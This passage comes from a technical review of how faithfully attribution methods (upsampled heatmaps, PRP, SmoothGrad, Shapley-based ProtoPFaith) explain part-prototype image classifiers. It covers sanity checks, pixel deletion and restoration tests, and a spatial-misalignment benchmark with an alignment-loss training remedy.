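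Removing the logarithm changes what the network learns to score highly, because near-perfect matches no longer stand out as much. In the original network, reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score from 2.4 to 4.6, whereas in the modified network the same reduction changes the distance term by only 0.09 before weighting.

The estimates take a lot of computation. Wolf and colleagues used 32 network evaluations per input feature, or about 1.6 million per image if each pixel counts as one feature, and report a running time of roughly 90 minutes per image on an NVIDIA A100. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019), which introduced DASP, gives no guarantee that the method recovers the exact Shapley values. The formulas for the prototype layer also assume that the values entering it are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from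 overlapping parts of one photograph. The proof that Shapley values satisfy the axioms applies to the exact values, so it covers an approximation only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

The resulting maps show contours and body parts of birds and dogs, but also large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes take in most of the image, which fits the wide effective receptive fields that Kim and colleagues measured in similar backbones. There is therefore no obvious patch, such as a small box around a beak, to cut out and show. Wolf and colleagues admit that the maps are harder to interpret and leave the problem of making explanations both faithful and understandable to future work.

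### Removed and replaced by what?

A Shapley value depends on the baseline, the value that stands in for a missing pixel. Suppose a score is three times a pixel's value, and that value is 0.5. The pixel's Shapley value is 1.5 if the baseline is 0, zero if it is 0.5, and −1.5 if it is 1, and all three results satisfy the Shapley axioms.

DASP in its original form assumes a baseline of zero, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which suggests that one could adapt it to others. What zero looks like depends on how one prepares the images. Wolf and colleagues subtract an average colour from their bird and dog photographs, so zero is a dull grey. They scale their chest X-rays from 0 to 1, so zero is black. A pixel that already has the baseline colour cannot receive a share, because replacing it changes nothing. If a prototype matched the grey of a bird's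 breast or a dark area in an X-ray, a zero baseline would hide the very pixels that matched. (Gradient times input has the same blind spot, since it multiplies by zero.)

The baseline also determines the sum of the shares, which is the output for the photograph minus the output for a blank image. On the prototype's own training photograph the distance is zero, so the shares add up to the negative of the distance between the blank image and the prototype. Strictly speaking, the map shows which pixels bring a blank image closer to the prototype. It is sensible to ask which pixels do this, but people who ask what a prototype "looks at" may not realise that this is what they are asking.

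Most of the intermediate images in the calculation are photographs with random pixels blanked out. The network was not trained on such images, so part of a pixel's share of the similarity score may reflect how the network responds to missing pixels rather than how it matches birds.

### Maps that survive random weights

A map can look convincing and still depend little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and redrew the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, did not.

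When gradient times input kept its signs, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high and the bird was still visible, because multiplying by the pixel values draws its outline whatever the gradients are. The SmoothGrad maps of Xu-Darme and colleagues may have the same problem, since they also multiply by the input and then take absolute values.

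PRP has a deeper problem. Sixt and colleagues found that most methods with altered backward rules, including LRP with the positive-only rule, fail the test because each layer mixes the relevance a little more when every share is positive. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, and the second passes on 40 and 60 per cent. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the first neuron below holds 70 per cent after one layer, 61 per cent after two and 58 per cent after three. If it all starts on the second, the figures are 40, 52 and 56 per cent. The result soon barely depends on the starting point, which is what the method is supposed to explain. Negative shares can prevent this.

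In their demonstration on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. They also tested the combination of rules that PRP uses below its similarity layer. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed how strongly those maps highlighted each broad region, but the details stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

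Sixt and colleagues did not test prototypes, and PRP has an advantage over the class explanations they studied because it starts from a single cell instead of spreading relevance over the whole grid. The location of the highlighted region should therefore depend on which cell matched best, but the pattern within that region may depend much less on which prototype the cell matched. If so, two different prototypes that match the same cell would get nearly the same map. In the horse maps, different prototypes highlighted a rider, the grass and the watermark, so PRP doesn't always produce the same map, but those prototypes may have matched different cells. The two stop-sign prototypes that responded strongly to noise still marked the yellow square, as one would expect if the map depends little on the prototype.

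Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that people read too much into the test. They have two main arguments:

- Noise does well on it. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated, so a method that produced pure static would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are partly static.
- A faithful map should survive some randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass matter. Features with strong activations also tend to contribute strongly under random weights, and in ResNets part of the signal skips the randomised layer altogether.

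Binder and colleagues also measured how far the output of three ImageNet classifiers fell after blurring the regions that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use a test of this only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test is also fragile because its results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed for the purpose.

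The reply deals well with the weight test, but not with the cat and the spaniel, where the map stayed the same for the same network and photograph even though the class being explained changed. A map can do well in a test that blurs its top regions simply by highlighting the prominent parts of the object, without distinguishing one class or prototype from another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats both reliability under occlusion and insensitivity to random weights as real, and offers a joint explanation for them. For PRP, the informative experiment would be to swap the prototype while holding the winning cell fixed.

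This objection does not apply to the other two methods. Sixt and colleagues note that the mixing problem does not affect averaged gradients or methods that only vary the input, such as Shapley values.

### An interpretable model with a post-hoc explainer

ProtoPNet's appeal was that it would remove the need for post-hoc explainers, which are applied to a finished network. Critics distrust these explainers because nothing in the network guarantees that their estimates are correct. All three methods in this section are post-hoc explainers. If ProtoPNet needs one of them to show what it matched, the benefit of its special architecture is open to question.

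Gautam and colleagues argue that the architecture keeps its benefits because the network still represents each class by a few prototypes and compares new photographs with them. Wolf and colleagues distinguish more precisely between the decision, which is a linear function of the prototype distances and can be inspected, and the heatmap meant to show where in the image each distance came from.

The exact parts of the explanation are still useful. The class score is a weighted sum of the prototype scores, so a user can remove a prototype and calculate the effect on every class. The training photograph behind each prototype and the grid cell with the highest similarity score are also known exactly.

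The claim that the woodpecker's score of 6.499 in the earlier example came from its head is still an estimate, whichever map one uses. It is narrower than the estimate an explainer makes for an ordinary classifier, because it concerns one similarity score rather than the whole decision. But it still has to account for the entire backbone, which does most of the computing and is as opaque as in any other network. The claim "this looks like that" depends on two such estimates, one for the test photograph and one for the prototype.

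Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, go further and conclude that these models are "currently not inherently self-explainable". Their reason would hold even with a perfect attribution method. Two patches can be close in the network's feature space without looking alike to a person, and a heatmap of the right pixels does not show whether the network matched their colour, shape or some feature we have no name for.

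## Deleting and restoring the highlighted pixels

If the pixels highlighted in an attribution map produced the similarity score, erasing them should lower the score, and erasing pixels in the order given by a better map should lower it faster. One can measure faithfulness in this sense on a particular network without agreeing on axioms. The same test works for upsampled heatmaps, PRP maps and Shapley values, since each gives an order in which to erase pixels.

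### Erasing 2 per cent of a photograph

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran this test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For one prototype, one photograph and one map, it works as follows:

1. Find the latent cell that matches the prototype best and record its similarity score.
2. Paint the highest-ranked pixels black, up to a given share of the photograph.
3. Run the altered photograph through the network and read the score at the same cell.
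4. Divide the new score by the old one.

The ratio is near 1 if erasing the pixels hardly affected the score and near 0 if the score depended on them. Xu-Darme and colleagues raise the erased share from 0 to 2 per cent (1,004 pixels) in steps of 0.1 per cent (about 50 pixels). They then multiply the area under the curve of ratios by 10,000, so a ratio that stays at 1 gives an area of 200, and lower areas mean more faithful maps.

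In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, erasing pixels in the heatmap's order of importance barely changed the score. Erasing 1 per cent of the image in SmoothGrad's order cut the score to roughly 15 per cent of its original value, and erasing 0.3 per cent, or about 150 pixels, in PRP's order had the same effect.

Reading the score at the same cell is the right way to find out where that cell's score came from. But ProtoPNet itself would take the maximum over the whole grid again, and a different cell might then have the highest score. A large fall in the ratio therefore need not mean an equal fall in the score that reaches the classifier.

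They trained five networks, with accuracies of 71 to 75 per cent for ProtoPNet and about 83 per cent for ProtoTree. They tested the maps on the prototypes' own training photographs and on test photographs. For ProtoPNet they used the ten test patches most similar to any prototype of the predicted class, and for ProtoTree the patches the tree had judged to match.

The table gives the area for prototypes, then for test patches. For the baseline in the last column, Xu-Darme and colleagues erased pixels according to a map of random numbers. This baseline comes from the shorter version of the paper, which gives average ratios, so the areas in the column are those ratios multiplied by 200.

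| Network | Upsampled heatmap | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 | 154 / 188 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 | 154 / 186 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 | 120 / 188 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 | 198 / 196 |
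| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 | 198 / 194 |

The heatmap does worse than PRP and SmoothGrad in every row, but by very different amounts. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, it scores 196, which is barely distinguishable from random. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, it beats the random map by 72 points, compared with 80 for SmoothGrad, so it does nearly as well as the better method. Only the ProtoTree rows support the claim that upsampled heatmaps are worthless.

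### Why the gap is small for ProtoPNet

Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute the small gap on the birds to cropping. They cropped the photographs to the bird for ProtoPNet but not for ProtoTree. The top 2 per cent of the heatmap's pixels form a compact blob roughly 36 pixels across. If the heatmap is off by 40 pixels and the bird is 80 pixels wide, the blob may well land on a twig. If cropping has enlarged the bird to 200 pixels, the same error probably leaves the blob on the bird, where deleting those pixels still removes something useful.

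This is plausible, and the results on cars give it some support. With the same model and backbone, the gap between the heatmap and PRP for prototypes is 30 points on the cars and 16 on the cropped birds. But the random map also does better on the cars, so the two datasets differ in more than cropping. Nobody has tested the effect of cropping directly by comparing one type of network on cropped and uncropped versions of the same birds.

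ProtoPNet's areas also can't safely be compared with ProtoTree's, because the two models use different scoring formulas. Suppose that erasing some pixels of a prototype's own training photograph raises the squared distance from 0 to 0.01. ProtoPNet's score falls from 9.2 to 4.6 (if ε is 0.0001), a ratio of 0.5. ProtoTree's score, which Xu-Darme and colleagues calculate as an exponential of the squared distance, falls only from 1 to 0.99.

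A disturbance that barely changes ProtoTree's score can therefore halve ProtoPNet's. This may be why the random map lowers the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by a quarter to two-fifths and those of ProtoTree's by almost nothing. The two models' feature vectors may also differ in scale, so one can't simply correct for the formula. Only comparisons along a row of the table are safe.

Xu-Darme and colleagues offer another explanation, that ProtoTree's prototypes respond to larger regions. When they extended the PRP test to 10 per cent of the image, the average ratio fell below 0.2 before the area reached 2 per cent for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, but only at around 7 per cent for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19. They suggest that ProtoTree does not concentrate on very small details because it shares its prototypes among all classes.

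In the supplement, the ratios for ProtoTree's prototypes stay close to 1 until the erased share reaches about 1 per cent, then drift towards 0 as it grows from 1.5 to 4 or 5 per cent. The main test stops at 2 per cent, just as ProtoTree's scores start to fall. The longer curves are for PRP and SmoothGrad, so the heatmap might still catch up before 7 per cent.

### Does the network look at birds or at branches?

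For each photograph, the bird dataset includes a mask that marks the bird's pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the masks to check whether prototypes fall on birds at all. They treated the top 2 per cent of pixels in each map as a patch and called it irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. The table gives the share of irrelevant patches, for prototypes and then for test patches.

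| Network | Upsampled heatmap | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% | 11.4% / 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.3% / 8.0% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, uncropped | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |

Upsampled heatmaps place more than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its matches in test photographs almost entirely on background, which would reasonably lead a user to conclude that the model is badly biased. PRP maps place only one prototype there. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that upsampling creates a "false sense of bias" that more faithful maps largely remove.

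This conclusion holds only if the PRP maps are faithful. A method that ignored the network and highlighted whatever object it found in the photograph would place no patches on background, so even a network that recognised birds entirely by their perches would pass the test. This is a concern here because there are doubts about how far the SmoothGrad and PRP maps depend on what the network has learned.

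The deletion test provides some of the missing support. On the same ProtoTree, deleting the pixels highlighted by PRP lowered the score more than deleting those highlighted by the heatmap, by 153 to 196 for prototypes and 130 to 190 for test patches. The pixels PRP highlights therefore matter, and they are seldom pure background, so the bird probably contributes to many matches for which the heatmap shows only a branch.

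Even if the bird contributes to the score, the background may contribute too. An area of 130 means that, averaged over the test, 65 per cent of the score remains after PRP's top pixels are erased, and that remainder could come from anywhere in the photograph. The threshold is also lenient, since a patch counts as relevant with only 6 per cent of its pixels on the bird. The two supposedly better methods disagree with each other. SmoothGrad puts 17 times as many prototypes and 29 times as many test patches on the background as PRP does.

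For ProtoPNet with VGG19, most of the apparent bias remains under PRP, which still places 10 per cent of the prototypes and 16.6 per cent of the test patches on background, even though the photographs were cropped. So the false alarm mainly concerns one ProtoTree. The masks would also allow a direct check without a heatmap, by painting over the whole background, keeping the bird and measuring how much of each score remains.

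### Restoring pixels to a random image

Erasing pixels identifies those that are necessary for a score, which may be only some of those the network uses. Suppose a match requires both a beak and an eye. Erasing the beak alone destroys the match, so a test that erases the beak first will make the network appear to use nothing else. For the same reason, the erased area may be much smaller than the effective receptive field when the ratio falls below 0.1, although Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the two are close in size. Conversely, if either of two eyes is enough for a match, erasing one changes nothing, even though the network uses both.

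The Relevance Ordering Test works in the other direction and looks for pixels that are sufficient. It comes from Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They call a set S of pixels relevant if the score stays nearly constant when one keeps S and randomises everything else. They measure the damage as

D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ]

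where Φ is the classifier's score, x is the original image, y is an image that agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere, and E is the average over the random parts. The ideal explanation would be the smallest set with little damage. Macdonald and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation to it in general, unless P = NP.

So they compare existing maps instead. The test starts from a random image, restores the original pixels in the order given by the map, and tracks the score. It repeats this for many random images and averages the score curves. The faster the score returns to its original value, the better the map.

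Gautam and colleagues used the test to compare PRP with the upsampled heatmap, tracking a prototype's similarity score instead of the class score. They tested the network trained with a yellow square on half of its stop signs, using 50 photographs of stop signs without the square. They averaged the curves over the photographs and then over the ten stop-sign prototypes, and repeated the test with the square added to the same photographs. As a baseline, they restored pixels in random order.

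Restoring the pixels highlighted by PRP raised the similarity score faster than restoring those highlighted by the heatmap, both with and without the square. The same was true of the score for the stop-sign class. Gautam and colleagues present these results as curves without summary numbers, for one class in one network, so the results show which map did better there but not how large an advantage to expect elsewhere.

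The two prototypes that respond strongly to random noise already have high scores before any pixels are restored, so no order of restoration can raise their scores much.

Carmichael and colleagues later reported two summary measures that make such curves easier to compare. The first is the area under the curve, scaled by the gap between the random image's score and the original score. The second is the percentage of pixels needed to recover the original score. With these measures, they find that PRP does better than the heatmap on a ResNet18 but worse on a ResNet50.

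### ProtoPFaith's factor of 1,000

Wolf and colleagues report a far larger advantage for ProtoPFaith, which beats the upsampled heatmap by a factor of more than 1,000 in all eight of their experiments.

They erase pixels too, but they track the squared distance to the prototype instead of a similarity score, and use only the prototype's own training photograph. The distance starts at zero in that photograph, so it can only rise. They set the pixels to zero one at a time in the order given by the map. After each step they subtract the current distance from the starting distance, then add up these differences over all steps and prototypes. The total is negative, and a more negative total means a better map. They tested 100 randomly chosen prototypes in each bird or dog network, and all 14 in each chest X-ray network.

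| Network | Upsampled heatmap | ProtoPFaith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNeXt50 | −0.000446 | −3.721 | about 8,300 |
| Dogs, ResNeXt50 | −0.001767 | −1.851 | about 1,050 |
| Chest X-rays, plain ConvNet | −0.001360 | −8.816 | about 6,500 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet | −0.000012 | −31.913 | about 2.7 million |

The factor is a ratio between two rises in squared distance, and it is so large because the denominator, the heatmap's rise, is almost zero. A tiny change in that denominator changes the ratio by thousands. The factor doesn't mean that ProtoPFaith is a thousand times more accurate or finds a thousand times as many of the right pixels. The largest factor comes from a network whose training had collapsed, leaving one distinct prototype for one class and two for the other. Wolf and colleagues note the collapse and attribute the even bigger gap to the duplicate prototypes.

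The choice of squared distance also makes the gap look larger. Suppose one treats the two bird values as typical squared distances and puts them through ProtoPNet's original log formula. The heatmap's deletions would leave 82 per cent of the maximum score and ProtoPFaith's would leave about 3 per cent. That is still a big difference, and it favours ProtoPFaith, but few people would describe it as a factor of 8,300. (The conversion is rough. The printed formula divides the total by the number of classes plus prototypes plus steps, minus one, so the values are not true averages. The divisor cancels in the ratio.)

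The test also favours ProtoPFaith, because its Shapley values estimate the effect of replacing pixels with zeros, which is what the test does. Its lead might be smaller if the test blurred the pixels or filled them with another colour.

More seriously, Wolf and colleagues compare ProtoPFaith only with the heatmap. Erasing pixels in random order would have been a useful control, because the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels lie next to each other, while ProtoPFaith's can lie anywhere in the image. If erasing randomly scattered pixels also raised the distance hundreds of times more than erasing one small blob, much of ProtoPFaith's advantage would come from the scattering.

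### Unnatural images and scattered pixels

The main objection to all tests that delete or restore pixels is that a score might fall either because the erased pixels were important or because the altered photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training and the network handles it badly.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, give evidence that the images do become unnatural. They masked 100 bird photographs step by step and recorded a ResNet50's representations of them. They then plotted these in two dimensions, using a method called UMAP, alongside the representations of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40 per cent of the image masked, the representations were already well away from the unaltered ones, and they converged on a single point as the images went black. Blurred images also drifted away, but apparently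 less far.

Xu-Darme and colleagues cite this work as their reason for deleting no more than 2 per cent of the pixels. This precaution is sensible because the drift is gradual, and a photograph with 98 per cent of its pixels intact should be closer to normal than one with 60 per cent. But Gomez and colleagues did not test 2 per cent specifically, so their result supports the precaution but does not show that it is enough.

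The erased area is also a poor guide to how much of the network's computation changes. The first layer of ResNet50 has windows 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2, which gives 112×112 output positions. A black square of 32×32 pixels covers 2 per cent of the photograph and falls within the windows of about 3 per cent of those positions. If one scatters the same number of black pixels at random, about 63 per cent of the positions have at least one in their window. Each isolated black dot also creates sharp edges that no bird has. (Xu-Darme and colleagues smooth the PRP, SmoothGrad and random maps slightly, so their erased pixels form small clumps and the true figure lies somewhere in between.)

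Scattering alone cannot explain PRP's low areas on the birds in ProtoTree. The random map also scatters the deleted pixels, but it leaves 99 per cent of the average score for prototypes and 97 to 98 per cent for test patches. PRP leaves about 77 and 65 per cent on the birds.

The objection is stronger for ProtoPNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the random map reduced the prototypes' average score to 77 per cent on the birds and 60 per cent on the cars. The same effect could explain some of PRP's and SmoothGrad's success on these prototypes. But the heatmap's single blob lowered the score more than the random dots did in every row of the table, so its shape is not an overwhelming disadvantage.

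The random map is still an imperfect control because it spreads its dots over the whole photograph, whereas PRP concentrates them in the part that the winning cell responds to most, where dots may lower the score more. A better control would scatter the same number of random dots within the region that PRP highlights. If those dots lowered the score as much as PRP's own pixels, PRP would have found the right region, but its choice of pixels within that region would be no better than random. One could also blur the PRP map until its top 2 per cent formed a single blob, and compare that with the heatmap's blob.

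Another remedy is to blur pixels instead of blackening them. *Poly-CAM* (2022) does this because deletion and insertion are likely to produce images unlike natural ones. Blurring remains common. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces pixels with a heavily blurred version, 1.8 per cent at a time, until none of the original is left. Each step alters nearly as much of the image as Xu-Darme and colleagues allowed in total.

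Results can depend heavily on how the pixels are erased. Gomez and colleagues compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on birds with several standard methods for explaining an ordinary ResNet50. The prototype models did roughly ten times worse in the deletion test, which blackens the image and where lower scores are better. ProtoPNet scored 0.30 and ProtoTree 0.21, against 0.02 to 0.04 for the ResNet50 maps. They did clearly better in the insertion test, which gradually sharpens a blurred image and where higher scores are better, with 0.37 for ProtoPNet and 0.43 for ProtoTree, against 0.16 to 0.27 for the ResNet50 maps.

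This comparison put the prototype models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it tested the map of a single prototype by its effect on a class score that depends on many prototypes. The networks also differ, so masking may simply affect some networks' scores more than others. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on either test alone.

*Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) points out that restoring pixels to an empty canvas can also bias the model, because the restored pixels form shapes. A fine-grained map might trace the letters on a stop sign, which a blob could not, and the score might recover because of the outline. The Relevance Ordering Test starts from noise instead of an empty canvas, which may partly hide the outlines, but an image of pure noise is very unlike the training photographs.

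Because of such drawbacks, *Poly-CAM* recommends visual assessment as the final standard. This is poor advice for part-prototype networks, since people came to trust the boxes because they looked convincing.

Deletion and restoration also use only the order of the pixels. Gomez and colleagues show that one can make a map look much more sharply focused without changing its result in these tests, as long as the ranking stays the same. A map can therefore do well while its colours suggest that the network used a far smaller region than it did. A test that stops at 2 per cent of the pixels never alters the other 98 per cent, so it cannot show whether changing the pixels outside the box would lower the score.

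## Changing the image outside the box: the spatial misalignment benchmark

Sacha and colleagues reverse the deletion test to find out whether the pixels outside the box matter. They keep the pixels inside the box fixed and change the rest of the image.

They use the term spatial misalignment for the dependence of a prototype's similarity map on pixels outside the region shown to the user. For a photograph x, they define its size as

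Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

where s is the similarity map and the maximum runs over every image x̄ that matches x inside the region. The region is the top 10 per cent of pixels in the upsampled heatmap. If Δ is zero, no change to the other 90 per cent can affect the map.

A box can pass a deletion test and still be badly misaligned. Suppose a score depends equally on a bird's head and on a branch, and the box contains only the head. Erasing the contents of the box halves the score, so the box appears to be in the right place. But painting over the branch, which is outside the box, also halves the score.

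Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because the map s includes all 49 latent cells and x̄ can contain anything outside the region. If someone pastes a second woodpecker's head into the opposite corner, the cell there should score higher. The map then changes and Δ is above zero, even if the original match depends only on its own pixels. The benchmark comes closer than the definition to measuring what a user wants to know, which is whether the score of the best match depends on pixels outside the box.

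### The attack

For each test photograph, the benchmark works as follows:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score.
2. Enlarge its similarity map with bilinear interpolation, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 10 per cent of pixels.
3. Alter the pixels outside the rectangle so as to lower that prototype's score as far as possible.
4. Run the altered photograph through the network, draw the new box and compare the results.

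The third step uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial images (images altered to mislead a network). It calculates how each pixel affects the score, changes every pixel slightly to lower the score, and repeats. Sacha and colleagues take 40 steps of at most 0.01 and limit each pixel's total change to 0.4, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 40 steps push it the same way. They do not say what scale the pixel values use. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see. On the standardised scale usually used for networks trained on ImageNet, it is about 23 levels.

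The rectangle covers at least 5,018 pixels, so the attack can alter up to 45,158. Sacha and colleagues chose this kind of change because it lets them control which pixels change and how strongly, without altering the photograph too much. It avoids the black patches used in deletion tests, although an image tuned to mislead a network is hardly natural either.

### Four measurements

Prototypical part Location Change (PLC) measures how far the box moves:

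PLC = 1 − (area of overlap) / (area covered by the two boxes together)

Two boxes of 60×60 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, overlap in a 40×60 strip of 2,400 pixels. Together they cover 3,600 + 3,600 − 2,400 = 4,800 pixels, so the PLC is 1 − 2,400/4,800 = 0.5, or 50%.

Prototypical part Activation Change (PAC) is the relative fall in the prototype's maximum score. With a PAC of 23.7 per cent, the woodpecker head that scored 6.499 in the earlier example would score about 4.96. The new maximum may come from a different latent cell, so if the match moves across the photograph to a cell with nearly the same score, PAC stays low while PLC is high.

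Prototypical part Rank Change (PRC) counts the prototypes of other classes that score higher than the attacked prototype after the attack, since none did before it. The fourth measurement is the network's accuracy before and after the attack.

The table gives averages over three training runs. PLC, PAC and accuracy are percentages. The first four rows are results on bird images for models with a ResNet34 backbone.

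| Model and test | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 / 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 / 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 / 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 / 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet, birds, VGG16 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 / 64.9 |
| TesNet, birds, VGG16 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79.3 / 72.6 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 35.3 | 28.4 | 6.4 | 88.1 / 78.1 |
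| TesNet, cars | 15.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 91.8 / 86.6 |

(Sacha and colleagues also list the change in accuracy, but some entries do not match the accuracies beside them. For ProtoPNet with VGG16 they list 4.8 points, whereas 71.0 and 64.9 differ by 6.1.)

None of the models has zero misalignment. For ProtoPNet on birds, changing the image only outside the box can reduce the average top score by nearly a quarter. In one of the paper's examples, the score falls by 75 per cent. These results are direct evidence from trained part-prototype networks, which the receptive field measurements could not provide.

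### Comparing the models

The averages are hard to interpret. For a 60×60 box, a PLC of 24 corresponds to a shift of about 8 pixels, which few users would mind. But the average would be about the same if the box stayed put in three-quarters of the photographs and moved somewhere completely different in the rest, which would bother users much more. PLC can also rise when the best match stays the same, because a weaker cell elsewhere can stretch the box.

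PAC depends on each model's scoring formula. As in the deletion tests, the same disturbance can lower ProtoPNet's log score far more than ProtoTree's exponential score. ProtoTree's PAC of 6.5 therefore doesn't show that it is better aligned than ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's box moves further than ProtoPNet's, and its accuracy falls more.

PRC is less sensitive to this problem because a formula that treats all prototypes alike does not change their order, however steep it is. But PRC does depend on how many prototypes a model has. ProtoPNet has ten for each of 200 classes, while ProtoPool shares a much smaller pool among the classes, so a PRC of 4.5 is a larger share of ProtoPool's prototypes.

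The fall in accuracy is a weak measure of misalignment. The attack targets one prototype's score, but the pixels outside that prototype's box include the wing or tail that other prototypes match. Damaging the wing should damage a wing match, even in a network whose boxes are all correct. (In a perfectly aligned network, the attack would find no useful change to make outside the box. Once it finds one, the other matches suffer too.)

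TesNet does best on most of the measures, and Sacha and colleagues looked into why. They trained it without one, then both, of the loss terms that ProtoPNet lacks. The results hardly changed, with PLC at 16.0 and 15.0 and PAC at 2.2 and 1.6. They therefore suspect that the cause is TesNet's similarity function, which projects each feature vector onto the prototype instead of using a distance. A less steep similarity function could by itself explain a low PAC, but not why only 2.9 prototypes on average overtake the attacked one, compared with 13.5 for ProtoPNet. Swapping the two models' similarity functions would be a better test of this explanation.

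ProtoPNet also does much better with VGG16 than with ResNet34, particularly on PAC and PRC. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's narrower receptive field, which is 212 pixels compared with 899 for ResNet34. But 212 pixels is still most of the photograph, so the nominal receptive field can't be the whole explanation. The accuracies do not show the same benefit, as TesNet loses 6.7 points with VGG16 and 5.8 with ResNet34.

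### Training the network until the box is right

PRP and the other attribution methods aim for a better map without changing the network. Sacha and colleagues instead keep the upsampled box and retrain the network so that the prototype's activation depends on the pixels inside the box. Their method therefore cannot explain an already deployed network, because retraining produces a different one, with different prototypes and possibly different predictions.

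The main addition is a second pass through the network for each training image:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the similarity maps.
2. Pick a random prototype of the image's class, enlarge its map and set all but the top 10 per cent of pixels to zero.
3. Run this masked image through the network and compute the same prototype's map again.
4. Add the distance between the two maps, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training objective.

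The added term, the alignment loss, penalises differences between the maps from the two passes. If the prototype's score depended on a branch outside the mask, that branch is missing from the second pass, so the maps differ and the loss rises. The extra pass lengthens training by about 40 per cent on average.

The second addition, masking augmentation, adds almost no overhead. Half of the training images get between one and six random rectangles, each with sides between 10 and 50 per cent of the image's. The rectangles contain grey, random noise, or the original pixels with noise added. If the tail is often masked during training, the network cannot rely on it to recognise the head.

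Sacha and colleagues trained each model with five values of λ, from 0 to 10, with and without masking. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the two additions. For ProtoPNet, the results with a λ of 10 where the alignment loss is in use are:

| Training | Birds: PLC / PAC / PRC | Birds: accuracy after attack | Cars: PLC / PAC / PRC | Cars: accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
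| Original | 24.0 / 23.7 / 13.5 | 68.2 | 35.3 / 28.4 / 6.4 | 78.1 |
| Alignment loss only | 18.3 / 2.9 / 4.8 | 66.5 | 21.8 / 1.7 / 8.4 | 78.5 |
| Masking only | 16.7 / 5.0 / 1.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 / 28.3 / 6.6 | 77.8 |
| Both | 8.5 / 1.7 / 1.6 | 74.0 | 12.5 / 1.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 |

With both additions, the improvement is large and ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs does not fall (76.5 per cent on birds and 88.0 on cars). On birds, random masking alone produces much of the improvement and raises this accuracy to 78.6 per cent. On cars, random masking alone produces no improvement, and the paper does not explain why.

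On cars, the alignment loss alone makes the attacked prototype's score very stable, with PAC falling from 28.4 to 1.7. Yet more prototypes overtake it than before, and accuracy after the attack barely changes. This could happen if training pushed the scores closer together. If two prototypes score 5.00 and 4.95, a 1.7 per cent fall in the higher score is enough to reverse their order.

The form of the loss makes this plausible. The loss compares whole maps, so it also penalises cells outside the mask for responding to their own pixels, which are blank in the second pass. A network could reduce this penalty by making its scores vary less everywhere, which would lower PAC without making the explanation more local.

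### Where the remedy works less well

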